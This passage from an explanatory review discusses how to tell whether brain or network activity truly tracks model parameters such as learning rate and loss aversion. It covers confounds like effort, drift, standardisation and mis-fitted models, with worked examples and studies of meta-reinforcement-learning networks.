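Thinking like a trader made people more willing to gamble, but taking someone else's perspective can make them less willing. In *Can taking the perspective of an expert debias human decisions?*, Białek and Sawicki (2014) gave people online a choice between a 90%, 70% or 30% chance of $5,000 and a smaller, certain sum. Half of the 78 people analysed chose for themselves, and half imagined what an honest and rational expert would advise. Those who imagined the expert were more risk averse, and their valuations were further from the expected value.

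In *Standing in Your Peer's Shoes Hurts Your Feats*, Białaszek, Bakun and colleagues (2016) had separate groups of students choose for themselves or imagine the advice of different people, using hypothetical money. They summarised each student's valuations in a score, with lower scores indicating greater risk aversion. The median was 0.23 for students choosing for themselves, 0.11 for an average student's advice, 0.19 for an expert's and 0.27 for an entrepreneur's. Only the average student's advice differed significantly from students' own choices, so the study did not confirm the earlier result for experts.

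In both experiments, the computer adjusted the sure amount after every choice. Someone who refused $2,500 for certain was next offered $3,750, while someone who accepted it was next offered $1,250. The instruction therefore changed the offers as soon as it changed a choice. This method measures risk attitude efficiently, but it loses the main advantage of instructions for comparing activation, which is that the gambles can stay identical. Białaszek and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a fixed list of ten choices and usable data from 52 people. The median number of risky choices was seven for people deciding for themselves and five for those imagining an average student's advice.

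Another difficulty is that these participants were predicting advice. Someone who thinks students are timid can report this accurately without becoming timid herself, and the fitted parameter then describes her opinion of students. If she were in a scanner, her brain activity would also include the activity involved in imagining another person's opinion.

### Risk attitude or the work of following an instruction?

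Even if the gambles match perfectly, the player has more to do in the trader block. She has to remember the instruction, resist her first reaction and perhaps keep a rough total. We would expect this extra work to produce the increase in prefrontal activity that Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found, whether or not the increase also reflects loss aversion.

Framing studies, which give no explicit instructions, have the same problem. *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the brain activity of 143 people in a framing task with results from thousands of earlier imaging studies. Their activity most resembled that of a resting brain when they chose in line with the frame, and that of a brain engaged in a task when they chose against it. The regions that De Martino and colleagues found could therefore reflect how much effort people put into the choice.

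Effort alone probably doesn't lower loss aversion. Solway and colleagues expected people who plan ahead more to be less loss averse, since the trader instruction involves thinking about future choices. They gave 117 people a separate task that measured planning, with no instruction about how to think, and found that those who planned more were more loss averse. This correlation between people can't show what happens when one person starts to plan more, but it suggests that the content of the trader instruction matters.

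To separate the effect of an instruction's content from the effort of following it, the experimenter can add an instruction that is just as demanding but shouldn't affect λ, such as asking the player to notice whether each possible gain is larger than the previous one. She would need to compare response times and difficulty ratings to check that the two are equally demanding, because similar-sounding instructions can have different effects. *The Neural Bases of Distraction and Reappraisal* (2010) compared two ways of controlling emotion, distraction and reinterpreting what one sees. Distraction lowered amygdala activity more than reinterpretation did and raised prefrontal and parietal activity more. A demanding control can also change β, as memorising five numbers seemed to do in the card game described earlier.

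In the perspective experiments, Białaszek and colleagues found a clear difference in risk aversion between imagining a student's advice and imagining an entrepreneur's (p < 0.001). These two tasks seem about equally demanding, so comparing them with each other would be better than comparing either with people's own choices, provided that everyone saw a fixed list of gambles.

Measuring activity at the outcome excludes the effort of choosing, but the player may still be following the instruction at that point. The amygdala result is stronger evidence against a general effect of effort, because such an effect should appear after wins as well as losses, and the change was specific to losses. The experimenter could strengthen this evidence by adding some gambles that the player has to accept, so that both blocks have the same wins and losses whatever happens to λ.

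Opposite instructions provide another test. One block could ask the player to make light of possible losses and another to dwell on them, with a neutral block and the demanding control for comparison:

| What a region's average activity follows | Neutral | Make light of losses | Dwell on losses | Demanding control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Effort | Low | High | High | High |
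| Attention to losses | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Giving players opposite instructions distinguishes a change in loss aversion (λ) from a change in effort, but not from a change in attention, because a player who dwells on losses also looks at them longer and thinks about them more. The experimenter could record eye movements, or show the loss and the gain one after the other for a fixed time, but neither method controls what the player thinks about.

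A player who hears the word "trader" may also gamble more just because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Gambles without losses can help distinguish this from a change in λ. Suppose her β is 0.5 per dollar, ρ is 1 and λ is 2, and she is offered a coin toss to win $10 or lose $6. She accepts 38% of the time. This rises to 56% if λ falls to 1.5, or if λ stays at 2 but she treats every gamble as worth an extra $1.50. If she instead chooses between a sure $5 and a coin toss for $10 or nothing, she gambles 50% of the time after the change in λ, but 68% of the time if she adds $1.50 to the value of every gamble. A higher ρ would also make her gamble more here, so this test can support a claim about λ but not one about ρ.

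Experimenters can replace the instruction with feedback, although that openly rewards compliance. *Training of loss aversion modulates neural sensitivity toward potential gains* used contexts and feedback to encourage people to choose in a more or less loss-averse way. The training mainly changed how strongly choices and brain activity responded to possible gains. This can still change λ, because λ is the weight of losses divided by the weight of gains. If the loss weight is 2 and the gain weight is 1, λ falls from 2 to 1.5 when the loss weight drops to 1.5 or when the gain weight rises to 1.33. In the softmax model, the rise in the gain weight also raises β by about a third. An experimenter who reports only λ would not distinguish these two changes, and might look for a change in the response to losses when only the response to gains had changed.

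## How can one tell that the parameter moved and that the activation follows it?

After running the blocks, the experimenter needs evidence that the learning rate differs between them, and then that the activation depends on the learning rate.

### Learning rate or inverse temperature?

A fit can confuse α with β, as the first worked example showed, because recent payouts affect choices through the product of the two. A payout k trials before the latest has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ in the player's expectation, so it changes the log-odds of choosing the machine by βα(1 − α)ᵏ per point. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing the machine divided by the probability of declining it.) Here are three players with the same product, αβ = 0.01:

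| Change in log-odds per 100 points | Latest payout | One earlier | Two earlier | Five earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

All three react equally strongly to the latest payout. A simple measure such as how often a player abandons the machine after winning nothing would rise if either α or β rose, so it can't show which one changed. The fit has to separate α from β by how quickly the influence of older payouts fades. That takes many trials, and trials on which the player's choice is almost certain add little information.

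Choices alone cannot separate β from outcome sensitivity, which is how much each point matters to the player. *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* (Schaaf, Miletić and colleagues, 2025) shows that multiplying every outcome by a factor γ has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by γ. Doubling β makes a player more decisive but leaves her prediction errors unchanged, whereas doubling her outcome sensitivity doubles her errors. The usual fit reports a doubled β in both cases. If her outcome sensitivity has doubled, a brain region that follows her errors will also seem to have become twice as responsive. Schaaf and colleagues suggest measuring outcome sensitivity separately, for example with a questionnaire, or looking for differences in response times.

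### Processes that the model leaves out

Players do things that the delta rule doesn't describe, such as tending to repeat a choice whatever it paid, and the fitted parameters absorb the effects. Suppose the slow learner from the worked example, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, also has a habit that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of whichever option she took last. She starts by expecting 50 points, chooses the machine and wins 100. Her expectation rises to 60, which gives log-odds of 0.5, and the habit raises them to 0.9. Without a habit term, the model would fit this choice tendency only with an expectation of 68, and so a learning rate of 0.36. She chooses the machine again and wins nothing. Her expectation falls to 48, but because of the habit she behaves as if it were 56. If the model's expectation had been 60 before this trial, the fall to 56 would imply a learning rate of only 0.07.

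The habit therefore looks like fast learning after wins and slow learning after losses. If one block contains more wins than the other, the fitted learning rate can differ between the blocks even though neither the habit nor the actual learning rate has changed.

Some players learn at different rates from positive and negative prediction errors. If the experimenter fits a single rate, as the slope of changes in stated predictions against prediction errors, the result is an average of the two rates, weighted by each kind of error's share of the total squared error. Suppose a player learns at 0.4 from positive errors and 0.1 from negative ones in both blocks. If positive errors make up 30% of the squared error in the first block and 60% in the second, the fitted rate rises from 0.19 to 0.28.

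With two machines, players may also forget the value of the one they aren't using. The gap between the two values then changes without any new payout, and a model without forgetting can account for the change only through learning or β. This could easily distort a comparison of stable and volatile blocks, because reversals make forgetting more visible. Katahira and Toyama found that the false difference in brain responses between their two simulated groups grew with the number of reversals.

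Adding terms for repetition, forgetting and separate learning rates to the learning model is a sensible start, but the experimenter can't list every process in advance. Katahira and Toyama suggest training a recurrent neural network, a flexible model with a memory of earlier trials, to predict the same choices. If its predictions depend on past choices and rewards in a way that the learning model's don't, the learning model is missing something.

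### Running a fixed learner through both blocks

Even a complete model can produce a false difference in learning rate between two blocks if one block is more informative than the other. Suppose all players have a learning rate of 0.1 in both blocks, but the estimates scatter around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.03 in one block and 0.2 in the other. A learning rate can't be negative, so the fit sets any estimate that would fall below zero to zero. The average estimate is then 0.10 in the more informative block and 0.14 in the less informative one.

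The best protection is to simulate a learner who doesn't change and see what the method reports:

1. Fit one learning rate and one inverse temperature to the player's choices in both blocks together.
2. Simulate a learner with these parameters in both blocks, using the real schedules and the real number of trials.
3. Fit the simulated choices separately in each block, exactly as for the real player.
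4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and compare the real difference in fitted learning rate with the simulated ones.

Suppose the real player's fitted learning rates are 0.25 and 0.40, a difference of 0.15. Suppose also that in simulations where the learning rate stays the same, the fitted differences average 0.04 and 5% of them exceed 0.17. The method then produces a difference as large as the real one at least 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so the experiment has not shown that the learning rate moved.

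The experimenter should repeat the simulation with other kinds of learner:

| Simulated learner | What the fit should report |
|---|---|
| α and β stay the same | No difference |
| Only β changes | A difference in β alone |
| Only α changes | A difference in α alone, of about the right size |
| Nothing changes, but she repeats choices or forgets | No difference |

This is parameter recovery done separately in each block. An ordinary recovery check can miss the problem, because α and its estimate can correlate well across simulated learners even if the estimates are too high in one block. The check in the second row fails especially often when there are few choices, and a failure means that a reported change in learning rate may be a change in decisiveness.

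Many researchers stabilise their estimates with a hierarchical fit, which assumes that individual learning rates come from a shared distribution and pulls uncertain estimates towards its average. Katahira and Toyama point out that using one distribution for everyone hides part of a real difference between groups, while using a separate distribution for each group may create a false difference. Both problems also arise when comparing blocks, so researchers should use the same hierarchical fit for the simulated data as for the real data.

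### Writing the regression

Once the learning rate has passed these checks, the experimenter can ask whether the activation differs between blocks by more than the trial variables can explain. For a neuron's firing or a region's response on trial t, a suitable regression is

y(t) = b₀ + b₁B(t) + b₂V(t) + b₃δ(t) + b₄|δ(t)| + b₅RT(t) + b₆t + ε(t)

B is −½ in the slow block and +½ in the fast one, RT is the reaction time, t also stands for time in the session, and ε is noise. The coefficient b₁ is the difference between the blocks after adjusting for the other terms. The regression omits the payout because it is the sum of V and δ and would add no information. If the player chooses between the machine and a sure 50 points, the regression also needs a term for the distance of V from 50, which determines how hard the choice is.

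Schaaf and colleagues show that a neural response lasting twice as long produces almost the same scanner signal as one twice as strong, at least for responses of up to about a second. So if players take longer to decide in the fast block, many regions will look more active in it.

The earlier neuron adds half a spike for every point of error, so it fired about one spike per second more in the fast block with the graded payouts. If the experimenter uses the correct learning rates, 0.1 and 0.5, the regression gives b₄ = 0.5 and b₁ = 0. But if she uses 0.3 for both blocks, b₁ is about one. If a neuron's response follows the square of the error rather than the error itself, about an eighth of the false difference remains even with the correct learning rates.

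To test whether the region responds more strongly to errors when learning is fast, as Mah and colleagues did for dopamine, the experimenter adds a term b₇B(t)δ(t). If the region's activity follows the update, αδ, b₇ would be positive. If it follows the learning rate itself, b₁ would be positive instead, or negative if the region is more active when learning is slow.

With only two blocks, the block and time terms correlate at 0.87, so the regression can hardly separate a difference between blocks from a steady trend. With four blocks of equal length in the order fast, slow, slow, fast, the correlation is zero.

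### When the wrong learning rate matters

Wilson and Niv concluded that the learning rate used to compute prediction errors hardly affects the results, whereas Katahira and Toyama concluded that it can affect them a great deal. Both are right, because they used the same regression to answer different questions.

Wilson and Niv wanted to know whether researchers could still find a region that follows prediction errors if they used the wrong learning rate. The answer depends on how closely the two series of errors correlate. When payouts are independent and have a fixed average, errors computed with learning rates α₁ and α₂ have a correlation of

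(α₁ + α₂)√((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂))

The correlation between prediction errors computed with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.92, and it never falls below about 0.71, even with one rate near 0 and the other at 1. For most of the 16 people whose data were reanalysed for a fixed schedule, the best learning rate fit the brain data barely better than the worst.

They also found, in a second data set with drifting rewards, that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated significantly with prediction errors when they assumed a low learning rate and with values when they assumed a high one. The region was clearly related to reward, but its apparent role depended on the assumed rate.

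Katahira and Toyama asked whether a region follows prediction errors equally strongly in two groups. In their simulation, one group learned at 0.2 and the other at 0.4, both had a true slope of 1, and the analysis used 0.3 for everyone. By the formula above, the errors computed with 0.3 correlate at 0.99 with the true errors in both groups. But the estimated slope is

(2 − α̂)(α + α̂) / (2(α + α̂ − αα̂))

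where α is the true learning rate and α̂ the assumed one. This gives 0.97 in the slow group and 1.03 in the fast group. A difference of 6% is unimportant to someone who wants to find the region, but it is the whole result for someone comparing the groups. With 20 simulated people in each group and 100 trials per person, the false difference was significant (d = 0.68, p = 0.039).

Collecting more data makes this worse because the noise shrinks while the bias stays the same. Under the noise assumed by Katahira and Toyama, their formulas imply a t-value of about 2 for the false difference if 20 players each complete both conditions in 100-trial blocks, and about 4 if each block has 400 trials.

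Values are much more sensitive than errors. The table shows what the regression would report for a region whose true slope is 1 in both of our player's blocks, with payouts scaled to have a standard deviation of 1:

| | Slow block (α = 0.1) | Fast block (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Region follows δ, learning rate of 0.3 for both blocks | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Region follows V, learning rate of 0.3 for both blocks | 0.46 | 1.31 |
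| Region follows δ, correct rates, standardised in each block | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Region follows V, correct rates, standardised in each block | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Region follows δ or V, correct rates, not standardised | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Standardising a series means dividing it by its standard deviation, which many researchers do to put different variables on the same scale. Prediction errors and values vary more when learning is fast, so standardising divides them by a larger number and makes the slope steeper. Schaaf and colleagues therefore recommend leaving prediction errors unstandardised. They also show that the slope is underestimated if the learning rate falls during the task but the model keeps it constant. This could produce a false difference between blocks if the rate fell in only one of them.

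Comparing blocks raises a problem much closer to Katahira and Toyama's than to Wilson and Niv's. Separate learning rates remove the bias in principle, but their estimates are noisier, and the noise can hide a real difference in activation. Katahira and Toyama therefore recommend reporting the results under several ways of fitting the model. They mention a depression study by Kumar and colleagues in which the reduction in patients' response to reward prediction errors was just as large with individually fitted learning rates. That result is harder to dismiss, though forgetting could still explain it.

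### Slow drift

Brain signals also change for reasons unrelated to the task, such as when an electrode shifts, a scanner warms up, or an animal loses interest. A slow change that coincides with a switch between blocks looks like an effect of the manipulation.

A neuron that has nothing to do with learning can still fire differently in two blocks of trials if its baseline drifts. Suppose its spike count scatters around the baseline with a standard deviation of 2, and the baseline moves after each trial by a small random step with a standard deviation of 0.1. By a rough calculation, an ordinary t-test on two blocks of 100 trials would find a significant difference in about half of such neurons. With 200 trials per block, the proportion would rise to nearly three-quarters, because more trials average out the scatter but also give the baseline longer to drift. The t-test treats every trial as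 separate evidence, but two blocks provide only one comparison, however many trials they contain.

The remedy is to use more blocks and treat each block as one observation. Suppose the experimenter randomly draws the order fast, slow, slow, fast, and the neuron averages 14, 12, 13 and 15 spikes in the four blocks. The fast blocks average 14.5 and the slow ones 12.5, a difference of 2. The six ways to label two of the four blocks as fast give differences of 2, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −2. The real labelling gives the largest difference, which would happen by chance one time in six, so the one-sided p-value is 0.17, the smallest possible with two fast and two slow blocks.

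| Blocks | Balanced labellings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.004 |

This test assumes nothing about the form of the drift, but the experimenter must have drawn the block order at random from the orders she counts. If she alternates conditions and tosses a coin only for the first block, there are two possible orders and the p-value can't be below 0.5. If she randomises the order within each of four pairs of blocks, there are 16 possible orders and the smallest p-value is about 0.06.

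In a study of many people, each person can provide one comparison. If five people each complete two blocks in an order set by a coin toss and all show the predicted difference, the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. But neurons recorded in the same session may drift together, so fifty neurons from one animal on one day may amount to little more than one comparison.

### Drifting neurons mistaken for value neurons

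This problem caused a dispute about striatal neurons that seemed to represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each of two actions. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated an animal choosing between two actions over four blocks with different reward probabilities. They also simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and tested them with the standard regression on the two action values. The regression classified 42% of the drifting neurons as value neurons, when chance would give about 10%. It identified the same percentage of simulated neurons that did represent a value.

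Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and anaesthetised rats' auditory cortex with the simulated animal's action values, which were unrelated to the recordings. The regression still classified 36% of the motor cortex neurons and 23% of the auditory cortex neurons as value neurons. Repeating all four blocks didn't reduce the number of drifting neurons classified as value neurons.

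One proposed test compares each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and with those from many other sessions. A true value neuron should correlate more strongly with its own session, whereas a neuron whose activity merely drifts would not be expected to. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, the standard regression found value signals in 32% of neurons and the new test in 3.6%. However, the new test is less sensitive, detecting 29% of true value neurons in simulations, compared with 42% for the standard regression.

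Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), who had reported such neurons, replied with a reanalysis, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. They argue that the test is too strict when sessions resemble each other. Their rats always completed four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side switched with each block. The values in any two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposition, so even a neuron that truly encoded value could correlate strongly with the values from another session.

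Shin and colleagues also used a different test, which keeps the animal's behaviour and replaces the neuron with an artificial one. They split each neuron's spike counts over time into slow and fast waves, kept the strength of each wave, and shifted the waves in time at random. The resulting artificial neuron drifts about as much as the real one but has no connection to the task. They compared each real neuron with 1,000 artificial ones and found more value neurons than expected by chance in seven of the eight rat brain areas they examined. Under the stricter test, value signals remained in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

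The two groups also disagree about a common correction, which adds the neuron's activity on the previous few trials to the regression. It failed in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulations but worked in those of Shin and colleagues, who matched the amount of drift to their recordings. So whether the correction works depends on how persistently the neurons drift, which is hard to measure well in a few hundred trials. The reanalysis makes it unlikely that drift explains all the value signals, but a new experiment could still mistake drift for a signal. A block label stays constant even longer than an action value, so drift is at least as easily mistaken for a block signal as for a value signal.

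It is safer to design the experiment so that drift can't follow the condition. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend randomly mixing several contexts across trials, each with its own colour and fixed reward probabilities, and relating activity late in the session to those probabilities. In their simulations, this method detected 59% of true value neurons and misclassified 8.5% of drifting neurons as value neurons, about the chance rate. The two casinos described earlier mix learning rates in the same way.

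Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein make another criticism that applies even without drift. Researchers often classified a neuron as representing one action's value if the regression coefficient for that value was significant and the coefficient for the other value was not. But a coefficient can miss significance because of noise. In simulations, 38% of neurons that followed only the probability of choosing an action passed this test. The same mistake is easy to make with parameters. If activation correlates significantly with α but not with β, it may still follow β as closely as α, so the experimenter needs to test the difference between the two coefficients directly.

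### What strengthens the claim

The simplest addition is a return to the first condition. If the player learns slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, both her learning rate and the activation should rise and fall back. A steady trend can't produce this pattern, but a randomly drifting baseline will about one time in five. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested a related safeguard by discarding neurons that fired differently in two identical blocks, and too many drifting neurons still passed. The experimenter therefore needs to return to each condition several times, in a random order. She should also check that the player's behaviour returned, because if the activation falls back in the last block while the player is still learning quickly, it is probably following the cue or the schedule.

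Using three or more levels of the parameter also tests whether activation changes in the same order. With learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, activation in a region that follows the learning rate should rise at each step or fall at each step, while activation in a region that responds to difficulty may peak in the middle condition. Comparing activation with each player's fitted rates is better than comparing it with the condition labels, because a player who learned at 0.3 in both of the upper conditions should show no difference between them. Extra levels help little if another quantity also rises at every step, as the size of the prediction error often does.

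The strongest evidence comes from changing the same parameter in two ways with different side effects. Piray and Daw's crossed design provides a good pair, because raising volatility and reducing noise have opposite effects not only on prediction errors but also on uncertainty about the true average:

| | Learning rate | Variance of δ | Uncertainty, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift variance rises from 0.5 to 1.5 (noise variance 1) | 0.50 → 0.69 | 2.0 → 3.2 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
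| Noise variance falls from 3 to 1 (drift variance 0.5) | 0.33 → 0.50 | 4.5 → 2.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

If a region becomes more active in both cases, neither larger errors nor greater uncertainty can be the reason. Uncertainty was hard to separate from volatility in the study by Behrens and colleagues. The learning rate rises by similar amounts in the two cases, 0.19 and 0.17, so if a region's activity follows it linearly, that activity should also change by similar amounts.

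More generally, the change in activation per unit of learning rate should be about the same for both manipulations. Suppose higher volatility raises a player's learning rate from 0.2 to 0.4 and a neuron's firing by two spikes per second, while an instruction raises her learning rate from 0.2 to 0.3. The neuron should then fire about one more spike per second after the instruction. If its firing doesn't change, and the measurement is precise enough to detect a change of one spike per second, the neuron is more likely to be following volatility. The experimenter must test each manipulation separately, because a large effect of volatility could make the average of the two significant even if the instruction had no effect.

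The two manipulations should share as few side effects as possible, so two instructions that both require effort are a poor pair. For loss aversion, one could pair the trader instruction with feedback training, since the training doesn't ask people to keep a way of thinking in mind. Even then, the gain and loss weights should change in the same way under both.

### Comparing people instead of blocks

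Many studies correlate each person's estimated learning rate or loss aversion with how strongly a brain region responds, without changing either parameter. *Assessing inter-individual differences with task-related functional neuroimaging* (Lebreton et al., 2019) reviewed five years of research on individual differences in brain activation, and Schaaf and colleagues draw on its analysis of standardisation. Standardisation is as much of a problem here as in a comparison of blocks. It produces a positive correlation between learning rate and brain response even if every brain responds to a prediction error in exactly the same way.

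Using one learning rate for everyone causes a similar problem. Katahira and Toyama simulated 200 people whose true learning rates fell as their symptom scores rose, but whose brains all responded equally to prediction errors. When the analysis used a shared learning rate, the brain response seemed to weaken significantly as symptoms increased.

Even with these errors corrected, correlations across people can be confounded, because people who learn quickly may also be younger, more attentive or more interested in the money, and any of these could affect the brain signal. Comparing blocks within the same person removes every difference between people that is stable over the session. The two approaches can give opposite results, as they may for loss aversion, which was higher in people who planned ahead more but fell under the trader instruction.

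If activation follows the learning rate, people whose learning rate rises more between blocks should also show a larger change in activation, as Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found for loss aversion and the amygdala. A correlation between these changes is better evidence than a correlation between averages, because stable differences between people cancel out of both changes. But someone who ignored the manipulation will show little change in either, so differences in engagement alone can produce the correlation.

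Measured changes in the parameter and in activation are also noisy, because each is the difference between two uncertain estimates. If half of the variation in each measured change is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3 on average. With 20 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.77. With 100 people, the interval is 0.34 to 0.63. Failing to find a correlation in a typical imaging sample is therefore weak evidence against a link shown by comparing blocks.

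## What do such experiments show in trained neural networks?

An artificial neural network can complete thousands of blocks, compared with only a few for a person in a scanner. Experimenters can also read the activity of every unit in the network, which they can't do for all of a person's neurons. Researchers have changed both the learning rate and the risk attitude of such networks, but they have usually measured only the networks' choices.

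### A network that learns faster when rewards are volatile

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a recurrent network to choose between two slot machines. Such a network retains information about earlier trials by feeding its activity back into itself. One machine paid out with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. In some episodes p changed rarely and in others often, and only the rewards indicated which kind of episode it was. The network's inputs were its last choice, the resulting reward and the trial number.

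Engineers also use "learning rate" for the size of the steps by which training changes a network's connection weights. Wang and colleagues set this rate to 0.001 while training the network on this task, then froze the weights for testing. The network still adapted to each new episode because each reward changed the activity of its units, which influenced later choices. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, likewise explains that the weights stay fixed during a task while the network's internal state changes with experience. The delta rule's α describes how strongly a reward shifts the network's later choices, not the size of the training steps.

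To estimate the learning rate α, Wang and colleagues grouped the test episodes into blocks of ten, each entirely low or entirely high in volatility, and fitted the delta rule with softmax to each block. Models with a separate learning rate for each block described the choices better than models with the rate fixed at 0.5, and the fitted rate was higher in volatile blocks. They also fitted the choices of a simulated learner with a constant rate of 0.5 and recovered the same rate in both kinds of block. This fixed-learner check, described in the previous section, makes it unlikely that volatile episodes raise the estimate without a change in the learner's actual rate.

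The network didn't follow the delta rule exactly, though. The fit improved when Wang and colleagues added a lapse rate, the share of choices unrelated to value. The network may also have changed its learning rate within episodes, as people do after a sudden change.

These results all concern behaviour. Wang and colleagues didn't compare unit activity between the two kinds of episode, so they had no reason to match values or prediction errors. Anyone who made that comparison without matching them could mistake an error signal for a learning-rate signal.

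*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds modules that learn to make predictions to recurrent networks, and examines whether this helps the networks internally represent the beliefs of an ideal learner. For a machine with a drifting average, those beliefs include the uncertainty P, which rises and falls with the ideal learning rate as long as the noise stays the same. Finding that a network represents these beliefs well therefore doesn't show that it has a separate signal for the learning rate.

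### What a network makes possible

Freezing the weights removes practice effects, and resetting the internal state before each episode, as Wang and colleagues did, stops one block from affecting the next. Recordings also don't drift the way they can when an electrode shifts or a scanner warms up. With thousands of independent blocks, the block-relabelling test described earlier can detect tiny differences. But activity can still change steadily within an episode, particularly if the trial number is an input, so the experimenter should compare activity at the same trial number.

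The units of one network are no more independent than neurons from one animal, so a claim about networks in general needs several networks, trained from different random starting weights. In their first experiments, Wang and colleagues reported the average of the five best performers out of 100 training runs. This selection is reasonable for showing what such networks can do, but it could misrepresent how common a certain kind of unit is.

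The most useful advantage of trained networks is complete control over the inputs. The experimenter can give the network a prepared list of choices and rewards, regardless of what it would have chosen. A network with frozen weights can't lose motivation, as a person with yoked payouts can, but it may behave oddly if the list contains choices it rarely made in training. The experimenter can also save the network's state, play one outcome, then return to the saved state and play a different one, which is impossible with a person or animal.

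### The same payouts after different histories

These advantages allow a closer match than any of the human designs achieved. The following proposed experiment offers a choice between the slot machine from the first worked example, which pays 100 points or nothing, and a sure 50 points.

1. Train a recurrent network on episodes in which the machine's odds change rarely and episodes in which they change often. Show it the machine's payout on every trial, including trials on which it takes the sure amount.
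2. Freeze the weights, run thousands of stable and volatile histories of the same length, and save the network's state at the end of each.
3. Keep the histories that leave the network indifferent between the machine and the sure 50 points.
4. From each saved state, play the same short sequence of choices and payouts, called the probe.

Indifference matches the values without a fitted model. In the softmax rule, the log-odds of choosing the machine are β(V − 50), which for any positive β is zero only if V is 50. So if the first payout in the probe is 100, the prediction error is +50 after both kinds of history.

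Suppose the network's learning rate is 0.2 after a stable history and 0.5 after a volatile one, with β at 0.05 in both cases. The table shows the log-odds of choosing the machine, with the choice probability in brackets.

| | After a stable history | After a volatile history |
|---|---|---|
| Before the probe | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| After a win | 0.50 (62%) | 1.25 (78%) |
| After a win and another win | 0.90 (71%) | 1.88 (87%) |
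| After a win and then nothing | −0.10 (48%) | −0.63 (35%) |
| Average log-odds of the last two rows | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| That average divided by the log-odds after one win | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate (1 minus the row above) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The first win raises the log-odds by 50αβ, so it can't separate α from β. The experimenter returns to the state after the first win and tries both possible payouts. These average 50 points, so on average they move the value a fraction α of the way back to 50. The log-odds shrink by the same fraction, which doesn't depend on β.

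This calculation assumes that the network learns equally fast from positive and negative prediction errors. To check, the experimenter can repeat it with a probe that starts with a payout of zero. A network that learned at 0.3 from positive errors and 0.1 from negative ones would give an apparent learning rate of −0.13 with the original probe and 1.2 with the new one, so the problem would be obvious. A habit of repeating the last choice would also distort the result. Because the last choice is an input, the experimenter can correct for this by running each step twice, once with the machine as the last choice and once with the sure amount, and averaging the log-odds.

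Choosing histories that end in indifference also makes volatile and stable histories end differently. A learner with α = 0.5 returns to 50 points only when a win follows several zeros, or a zero follows several wins. Nearly all the volatile histories the experimenter keeps would therefore end in one of these patterns, whereas the stable ones could end in many ways. To remove this difference, she can give both kinds of history the same last four payouts, such as three zeros and then a win. A learner with α = 0.2 that started these four trials expecting 73 points will end at 50. A learner with α = 0.5 will end between 50 and 56 whatever it expected at the start, and she can keep the cases closest to 50. Half of the pairs should have the mirror-image ending of three wins and then a zero.

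On the first trial of the probe, the two runs have the same inputs, trial number, value and prediction error, but the size of the update differs, as it does in any such match.

If a network in this experiment responds differently to the same inputs with the same weights, its internal state must have been different. Showing that a program can classify the saved states as stable or volatile therefore adds little. The program may be using the learning rate, the estimated volatility, the uncertainty or a memory of earlier payouts.

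A better test is to train the program on one manipulation and apply it to another. With graded payouts, the experimenter could find the pattern of activity that separates high from low volatility, then check whether it also separates low from high noise. Higher volatility and lower noise both raise the learning rate, so a pattern that tracks only volatility should fail this check. The experimenter could then copy the pattern from a fast-learning run into a slow-learning one and see whether the network's choices shift more after the next payout.

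### Networks trained at different risk settings

Risk attitude can be part of a network's training. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the delta rule to

V ← V + 2αδ / (1 + exp(−bδ))

where b is the risk setting. At b = 0 this is the ordinary delta rule. If b is negative, disappointments count for more than pleasant surprises. With α = 0.1 and b = −1, an error of +1 raises the value by 0.054 and an error of −1 lowers it by 0.146. If payouts follow a bell curve with variance s², the value settles at their mean plus bs²/2.

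Delétang and colleagues trained five recurrent networks, each with a different value of b from −1 to +1. Each network played 20 rounds with a machine that always paid the same amount and another whose payouts had a variance of 0.5. Under the formula, the network at −1 should value the risky machine at 0.25 below its average payout, and the network at +1 should value it at 0.25 above. The researchers tested the networks on the same grid of payoffs and examined their choices in the last round. As b rose, the networks generally chose the risky machine at lower average payouts relative to the safe one.

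But the settings also changed other behaviour. The two risk-averse networks chose inconsistently over a wide range of payoffs, and in that range their choices seemed to depend only on the risky machine. Delétang and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. Assuming the same β for all five networks could therefore lead to wrong estimates of their risk attitudes. The networks also made their own choices in the first 19 rounds, so they had seen different payouts before the test.

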